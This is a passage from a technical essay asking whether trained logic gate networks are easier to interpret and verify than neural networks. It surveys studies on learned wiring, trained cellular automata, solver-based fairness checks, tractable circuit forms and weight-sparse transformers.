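Rüttgers and colleagues train the four entries of each gate's truth table directly instead of sixteen shares. This removes the ambiguity and needs a quarter of the parameters. It also stops the training signals for a function and its opposite from cancelling out, which had let little signal reach the early layers. Training took 8.5 times fewer steps. Accuracy on a test with a hundred classes of small photographs rose from 27.2% to 29.3%, so the method still does poorly on harder images.

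### Fewer gates and chosen wires

The early networks were fast but large. Their gates were wired at random, and they reached only 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small colour photographs into ten classes. In 2024 Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues raised this to 86.29% in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* by applying copies of the same small trees of gates at every position in the image. Their network has 61 million gates, about 12,000 times as many as the iPhone chip.

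More recent networks also learn their wiring during training. Each gate input starts with some or all of the possible connections as candidates, and softmax assigns shares to them as it does to the functions. *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (Kresse, Yu and Lampert, 2025) compared networks of three layers with 12,000 gates each on CIFAR-10. Learning the first layer's wiring raised accuracy from 49.8% to 56.1%. Fojcik and colleagues reached 60.98% with 256,000 gates.

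The reduction in size is greatest on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx et al., 2026) reports 98.45% accuracy with a single layer of 8,000 gates, while networks with fixed wiring had needed 384,000 gates for similar accuracy. Two layers of 8,000 gates reached 98.92%.

Apart from its effect on size, learned wiring should also help a reader because a connection to a particular pixel is at least evidence that the pixel matters. Random wiring reflects nothing about the task, yet it makes up most of the netlist, since specifying which two of 8,000 signals a gate receives takes 26 bits and specifying its function takes four. Petersen and colleagues don't store the random wiring because they can regenerate it from one starting number.

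Kresse and colleagues point out that these circuits are also extremely wide but only a few levels deep, unlike typical netlists. After three layers, a gate can depend on at most eight input bits, so a reader can write out its complete truth table in 256 rows. This makes the gate easier to analyze than a neuron with thousands of inputs, or than the 32-bit adder, whose highest digit depends on 64 bits. But the larger networks that Kresse and colleagues tested have 1,200 output gates for each class, and the answer depends on how many of them output 1.

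### The weights come back in the count

With a single layer like that of Mommen and colleagues, every gate tests two bits of the image and votes for one digit. Each digit has 800 gates. Suppose three of those for the digit 3 are x5 AND x9, x5 XOR x7, and x2 OR x9. With the formulas above, their combined vote is

x2 + x5 + x7 + x9 + x5·x9 − 2·x5·x7 − x2·x9

The other 797 gates add more terms of the same kind, so the score for a digit is a sum of input bits and pairs of input bits, each multiplied by a whole number. These multipliers are weights that arise when the circuit counts votes, though nobody trained them as weights.

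A reader can follow this model easily, and every term refers to identifiable parts of the image, but the reader would struggle to explain any further why the 800 tests together recognize a 3. The formula has the form that *RTLREX* fits to unknown circuits, so a similar tool might recover it exactly and prove it correct, but the result would still be a list of several hundred terms.

Predicting the model's behaviour is not easy in general either. Deciding whether some image can make at least k of the 800 gates output 1 is a version of a well-known NP-hard problem, even though each gate reads only two bits. A solver may still decide this quickly for a particular network.

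Netlist tools would probably make good progress on this circuit because most of its gates only count bits. Counting 800 bits takes about 790 full adders, or nearly 4,000 gates. If a designer builds the ten counters in hardware, they need about 40,000 gates, or five sixths of the circuit. A program that searched for adders could identify most of the gates and report a misleadingly high success rate without explaining any of the 8,000 that came from training.

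### What people have read in trained circuits

The clearest example of a legible trained circuit is also one of the smallest. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, a study from Google, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained circuits to control a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell uses the same rule to compute its next state from its own state and its neighbours' states. One circuit learned to turn a random grid into a checkerboard within twenty steps. It used 22 active gates, and removing those with no connection to the output left five.

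The automaton uses five gates, fewer than some single columns of an adder require, and anyone can tabulate what they do to one cell. Their effect on the whole grid is less obvious. When the researchers ran the automaton, they saw the pattern spread from the lower left to the upper right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. They also saw that the automaton works on a much larger grid and repairs itself after damage. They did not derive any of these behaviours from the gates.

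Another circuit in the same study learned the Game of Life, an automaton whose cells are either alive or dead. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive. A cell and its neighbours have only 512 possible combinations of states, and the researchers trained the circuit on all of them, so they know it is correct.

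An engineer could build this rule from 26 gates. Three full adders and a half adder count the neighbours, and nine more gates compare the count with two and three. The trained circuit uses 336 active gates, about thirteen times as many, though some may be removable, as most were in the checkerboard circuit. Miotti and colleagues print a diagram of the circuit but don't identify any of its parts. Their circuits for a lizard outline and coloured stripes use 577 and 465 gates. They suggest that circuit size increases with the complexity of the pattern, but the Game of Life circuit is also far larger than its rule requires.

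*eXpLogic* (Wormald, Koblah and colleagues, 2025) studied handwritten-digit classifiers with two layers of 2,500 gates, which averaged 91.2% accuracy. The researchers' program traces back from an output through the gates to the pixels, noting every inversion, then maps the pixels whose presence or absence supported the decision. To test the maps, the researchers changed images in the direction a map indicated and measured how soon the prediction switched. The maps were generally better than two standard methods at showing which pixels mattered.

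The same tracing let them extract a network for a single digit that was 87% smaller but lost 3.8% in accuracy for that digit. The maps simplify the logic by giving each pixel a single plus or minus sign. With an XOR gate, adding a pixel can raise or lower the output depending on the other input, so one sign cannot express its effect.

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) reports that small circuits trained on twenty classification tasks achieved accuracy comparable to or better than that of ordinary neural networks. These networks are mainly used for tabular data, where each input is a named column, such as a patient's age, so a reader can trace a decision as a combination of yes-or-no tests on familiar quantities. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (Yue and Jha, 2025) extends the approach to time series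 by first converting each one into a list of standard statistics.

The names in these models come from the data and would be just as useful in a small linear model. Size also affects legibility. Fojcik and colleagues note that earlier work on learned wiring aimed at interpretability stopped at about 2,000 gates because training became too slow. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes such networks as difficult to train and quick to saturate. It trains them to imitate an ordinary neural network, which raises their accuracy, and then discards the neural network. As with the DistilGPT2 circuit, someone who reads the imitation learns how it works, which may differ from how the original network worked.

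| Trained circuit | Size | What readers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard rule | 5 gates | Follow it, and predict one cell's next state for every input |
| Game of Life rule | 336 active gates | Follow it, and predict one cell's next state in all 512 cases |
| Classifiers for tabular data | Up to about 2,000 gates | Follow decisions, starting from inputs that already had names |
| Digit classifier | 5,000 gates | Follow decisions back to pixels, and partly predict which changes would alter them |
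| DistilGPT2 circuit | 240,439 literals (conditions in its logic) | Follow one decision, and name a few states by the words in them |

Of the four kinds of reading, only following was possible in all these examples, and it was never the main difficulty with netlists. Naming worked at the inputs, or by inspecting examples. None of the studies divided the learned logic into parts with separate functions, except where the designers had set the divisions before training.

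### Looking for adders and registers

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to reverse engineer a large trained logic gate network, by hand or with netlist tools. The fourth premise, that trained circuits may lack the regularities of designed ones, is therefore still a conjecture. Published research on these networks does give some idea of what an analyst would find.

Most logic gate networks have no registers, because they have no flip-flops. Tools such as DANA, which group flip-flops into multi-bit words, would have nothing to group. Rüttgers and colleagues mention versions with memory that translate German into English, and each cell in Google's automata stores between 1 and 128 bits. But training does not require these bits to form multi-bit words, and gradient descent can store each one wherever it is useful.

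The input bits are grouped into words. For CIFAR-10, Fojcik and colleagues encode each colour value as a seven-bit word, with each bit recording whether the value is above a certain threshold. An image becomes 21,504 bits whose grouping and order are known in advance. But a gate can combine a bit from one pixel with a bit from the far side of the image, so the grouping may be lost as early as the first layer.

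The other regularities also come from designers. They add the counters at the end, and they decide that all cells of an automaton follow the same rule, or that a network applies the same tree of gates at every position in an image. This repetition helps readers a great deal because they have to study each rule or tree only once. It helps in the same way in ordinary neural image models, which reuse the same weights across the picture.

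Kresse and colleagues looked for one simple kind of regularity in the learned part. They used a solver to find gates in the same layer that compute exactly the same function of the input. Removing these duplicates eliminated 161 of 32,058 gates when only the first layer's wiring was learned. It eliminated about 4,000 of 35,514 when the wiring was learned in all three layers, which left a circuit about the same size as the first. Synthesis had left a far larger share of obvious duplicates in the iPhone chip.

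Merging gates that merely tended to agree on the training images removed much more. It cut a network of 9,000 gates to about 4,500 and matched the accuracy of a network trained at the smaller size. But gates that usually agree are not equivalent, so the smaller circuit gives different answers from the original on some inputs. Anyone who simplifies a trained circuit this way gets an approximate explanation with small errors, which exact gates were supposed to prevent.

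Training might also produce more orderly circuits if it rewarded them. Li and colleagues suggest penalizing a network for the length of the circuit that describes it, but they have not tried this. Even a short circuit can be hard to read, as Strassen's algorithm for matrix multiplication shows.

The Game of Life circuit would be a good place to start looking for learned structure, because it has only 336 gates and computes a known function. An AI agent could probably work out the neighbour-counting rule from the 512-row truth table in a few minutes and prove that the rule is equivalent to the circuit. But that would not show whether gradient descent built something that counts neighbours, which would require searching the gates themselves for a counter.

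## What discrete logic makes easier

The five-gate checkerboard circuit from Google's study has encouraged people who hope for readable models. In an online discussion of logic gate networks, one participant argued that a person with enough time could in principle understand everything such a network does. Someone who analysed an ordinary neural network trained on the same task would probably work out an outline of its method, but couldn't rule out that something else was happening in the "error terms", the activity that the outline doesn't explain.

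Another participant replied that logic gate networks are not much more interpretable than neural networks, because both have millions of nodes. To understand either, a reader has to work at a higher level than individual components.

In response to Wentworth's argument about labels, the first participant agreed that readers need to know what the parts stand for, but added that they also need to know how the parts affect one another. This is easier to see when each part has few, exactly defined connections. The participant suggested rewarding a network during training for forming groups of gates that it can reuse, as an adder reuses its columns.

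These positions are compatible, because a complete explanation may exist for every gate network and still be too hard to find for one with 61 million gates. The practical question is how much gates help someone who has only part of an explanation.

### Explanations without error terms

Suppose a reader of the Game of Life circuit proposes that a cell will be alive at the next step exactly when three of its neighbours are alive now. A program can compare this rule with the trained circuit in all 512 cases, and it will find 28 disagreements. In each of them, the cell and exactly two of its neighbours are alive, so the reader can see that the rule is missing a condition: a live cell with two live neighbours survives.

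A larger circuit has too many cases to list, but a solver can search for one where the explanation and the circuit disagree, or prove that there is none, as LOCA's checker does. A solver can also show that an explanation is right to ignore certain gates, by proving that replacing them with constants leaves every output unchanged.

An explanation of a continuous network can usually be shown only to match the network closely on a sample of inputs, though proofs are sometimes possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins the full network to a copy in which everything outside a proposed subnetwork is held constant, and gives both the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that their outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other for every input in a chosen region. With logic gates, a proof can show that the outputs are identical for every possible input, and there are no rounding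 errors to allow for.

However, an exact explanation can include too much detail. A trained classifier may treat thousands of odd images in ways that nobody intended or cares about, and an equivalent description has to reproduce all of that behavior. Most readers would prefer a short rule with some exceptions. Gates also help here, because the exceptions form a definite set of inputs. If the circuit controls a valve, an engineer can use a solver to check whether any of these inputs opens it while the pressure is too high, and ignore the other exceptions.

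### Checking a property without an explanation

Sometimes a reader only needs to know that a model will never do a certain thing. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained logic gate networks to predict things about people, such as their income or whether they would reoffend. They then checked whether a person's ethnicity or gender could change the prediction. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each.

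The researchers wrote two copies of a network into one formula. The two copies receive descriptions of people who differ in ethnicity, say, and in nothing else. A solver then searches for a pair of people who get different answers, although the network is confident about the first. Confidence here is the winning class's share of the votes:

confidence = (votes for the winning class) / (votes for all classes)

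If the solver proves that no such pair exists, ethnicity alone can never change an answer given with that much confidence. The proof covers every description the network could receive, including descriptions of people not in the data.

For one network with 300 gates per layer, each of these checks took less than ten seconds. The researchers also searched for the lowest confidence at which the guarantee holds, which takes several checks. They finished this search within eight hours for all the networks except some that used a set of German credit records. The exceptions were most of the networks that used these records and had more than 100 gates per layer. The German records have 16 features per person, compared with seven to nine in the other datasets.

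Adding gates to the early layers made verification only slightly slower. Adding them to the last layer, where the network counts votes, made it much slower, but also gave the larger gain in accuracy (83.4% compared with 82.6% on the income data). The vote count, which makes a trained circuit hard to explain, therefore also seems to account for much of the time needed to verify it.

It is unclear how much of this speed comes from the gates. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the running times an earlier study reported for ordinary networks, so they left out a direct comparison.

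Binarized neural networks are also discrete, with neurons that output 0 or 1 and weights that are all 1 or −1, but a neuron can have hundreds of inputs. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a solver on 960 questions about whether changing a limited number of input bits could change a network's answer. The solver settled every question within 75 seconds, and in 835 cases it found a change that altered the answer. In the other 125, no such change existed, and for 124 of these a separate program, itself proved correct, could check the solver's proof within the time limit.

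Such checks are valuable because verifiers can be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that verifiers for ordinary neural networks have repeatedly given incorrect answers in annual competitions, and they found a bug in their own solver while developing the proofs. For now, answers about discrete networks are more trustworthy, but verifiers for ordinary networks can handle much larger models.

The experiment also gives a reason not to break everything into the smallest possible pieces. The researchers' solver treated each neuron as one unit that counts its inputs. It was on average 26 times faster than a leading general-purpose solver, which received each neuron as a collection of elementary logical conditions. The two programs differ in other ways, but a larger unit with a simple rule can evidently help both solvers and human readers.

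### Circuits that make hard questions easy

Counting the inputs that set a circuit's output to 1 is #P-complete in general, but it is easy if the circuit obeys certain rules. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use an example with a single neuron. It has binary inputs A, B and C and outputs 1 when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

If C is 0, either of the other inputs is enough to reach the threshold. If C is 1, the neuron needs both. One way to write this as a circuit is

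```
(NOT C  AND  (A  OR  (NOT A AND B)))   OR   (C AND A AND B)
```

In this circuit, no two parts joined by an AND share an input, no two parts joined by an OR are ever 1 at the same time, and NOT is applied only to inputs. Computer scientists call this form deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF.

The first rule makes the parts of every AND independent, so one can multiply their shares of ones. The second rules out double counting, so one can add the shares at every OR. Each input is 1 in half of all cases, which gives

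½ · (½ + ½·½) + ½·½·½ = ½

The neuron therefore outputs 1 for four of the eight inputs. The calculation visits each gate once, so it stays fast for circuits with thousands of gates and hundreds of inputs. Replacing the inner part with the shorter `A OR B` would not change the function, but it would break the second rule, because A and B can both be 1. Adding their shares would then give the wrong count.

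Shi and colleagues applied this idea to a small image network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy. The network takes 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white images, and all its neurons output 0 or 1, although their weights are ordinary decimal numbers. They translated it exactly into a 5,900-node sentential decision diagram, a stricter form of d-DNNF.

The diagram's 5,900 nodes are too many for a person to read, but researchers can use it to check claims about all 2^256 possible images. For one image of a zero, it showed that the network classifies every image with the same three white pixels as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels look like. An approximate explanation could have suggested this, but the exact one proves it. The researchers filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. They conclude that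 the network had learned only which pixels best separate the training images, not the conceptual difference between the digits.

They also compared two networks that distinguish ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all possible images, it takes 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's answer and 3.62 to alter the second's. Nearly all possible images look like random dots, so these averages are weak evidence about real digits. On the test images the difference was smaller, at 4.47 pixels against 2.61.

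A circuit in such a form can be very large. A program that could quickly turn every circuit into d-DNNF would also solve satisfiability quickly, since satisfiability is easy to check in this form. More precise weights can make the circuit larger. When the researchers translated a single neuron with 256 inputs into an ordered decision diagram, the diagram's size grew exponentially with the number of digits they kept in the weights. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy, so the extra precision was of little use in this case.

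The size of a diagram also depends on the order in which it tests its inputs. Suppose a diagram checks whether two 32-bit codes are equal. If it tests the first bit of both codes, then the second bit of both, and so on, it needs three nodes per bit, or 96 in total. If it tests the whole first code before the second, it needs a separate node for each of the more than four billion possible first codes. For multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers in any order, because every bit of one number combines with every bit of the other. A model that multiplies internally may therefore have no manageable diagram.

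### Sparsity without discreteness

A two-input gate is both discrete and sparse, since its output depends directly on only two signals in the network. People who compare gates with neurons often change both properties at once. Studying models that have only one of these properties can show which one makes a network easier to understand.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept continuous weights but forced most of them to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers trained these small language models on Python code and tested them on twenty simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than in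 ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The subnetwork for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The subnetwork is about as clear as a small circuit of gates, even though all its weights are decimal numbers.

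Another subnetwork determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and it also held for ordinary models of similar ability. They could predict the model's behavior on new inputs because they understood the average, which varies continuously.

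They also tested discreteness directly by restricting each node in a subnetwork to two values. This often worked, but not for every task. Some nodes did not reduce well to two values even though people could understand them, such as one that takes three values for text outside a list, in a list, and in a nested list. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated the restriction better, while sparser models had smaller subnetworks.

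The researchers explained only three tasks by hand. They chose tasks that seemed simple and spent roughly a day on each. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights on a larger scale. Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if it applies to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight there recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%.

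Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the OpenAI model, and 15% had a rule that reliably passed on new text. The most direct comparison is between two other models with the same architecture, where the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Most weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The rules also had to be tested on samples of text, whereas in a gate network they could have been proved.

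These studies suggest that much of the legibility people expect from gates comes from their having few connections. Discreteness may also contribute, since neither study trained a gate network of similar ability for comparison. Binarized networks, by contrast, are discrete but have many connections per neuron. Solvers can verify them, but a person trying to explain one neuron faces hundreds of inputs, as in an ordinary network.

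Gao and colleagues also estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built for weights that are mostly nonzero. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### What names add

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* includes a small gate model for diagnosing hepatitis C from blood tests. The model uses only four of the twelve available features. For one patient, it counted eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". The eight votes were based on five conditions on enzyme levels: ALP > 40.16, ALP > 40.62, AST ≤ 55.70, AST ≤ 55.09 and GGT ≤ 36.22.

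A reader can question this model as well as follow its decision. Two of the conditions are redundant, because a level above 40.62 is also above 40.16 and one below 55.09 is also below 55.70, so the model in effect gives some tests extra weight. Because the inputs have medical names rather than labels like x3, x7 and x9, a doctor would also notice that a *low* AST level counts towards disease, although a raised level is a common sign of liver damage. This may make sense in combination with the other tests, or the model may have picked up an accident of the data.

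The names help this much because the network is small, so a reader can trace a vote to a named blood test in a step or two. They would be much less useful if ten layers of unnamed signals lay between the vote and the test.

### What to require besides gates

A designer who wants a legible gate model could ask for what synthesis removes from RTL, such as names for intermediate signals. *LogicCBMs* (2025) places trainable gates on top of concepts that people have named, so the model describes a class of images as a logical combination of these concepts. A reader can follow that last stage in words. An ordinary neural network still has to recognize the concepts in the image, so Wentworth's doubts about labels apply to the recognition step.

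The designer could also fix how the gates fit together. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) builds networks from AND, OR and NOT operations arranged as IF-THEN rules, so a reader knows the role of each part before training begins. The networks of Yue and Jha have a looser structure, and a standard algebra program simplifies their rules after training. This removes redundant logic, but it cannot divide the network into parts if the network was not already built that way.

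For larger models, how the network is divided would matter most. A designer might split it into blocks that exchange only a few signals, and use the same block in many places. If no block had more than eight input bits, a reader could check any explanation of a block against at most 256 truth-table rows and then combine the results, as with the columns of the 32-bit adder. Later optimization would also have to preserve the boundaries between blocks, which can require extra gates. Keeping the heater's `too_hot` signal, for example, would have required one more gate. The final vote should also have few terms, since a sum of hundreds of votes is hard to explain and slow to verify.

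Each of these requirements rules out some circuits that gradient descent might otherwise find, so the model may become less accurate. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* suggests how much accuracy a model may lose by using gates, even without these requirements. On its twenty classification tasks, the gate networks were on average 8.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary neural networks, with a median difference of about 6 points. They did as well or better on two tasks. In letter recognition, they reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for the neural networks. The comparison favours the neural networks because the researchers had enlarged them until they outperformed the gate networks. Earlier work by Yue and Jha had found the two kinds about equally accurate.

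Training the gates to imitate the neural networks reduced the average difference to 5.6 points, if one picks the best of four training methods for each task after seeing the test results. It barely helped on letters, raising accuracy to 75.5%. None of these networks had to keep separate blocks or named intermediate signals, and nobody has yet measured how much those requirements would reduce accuracy.
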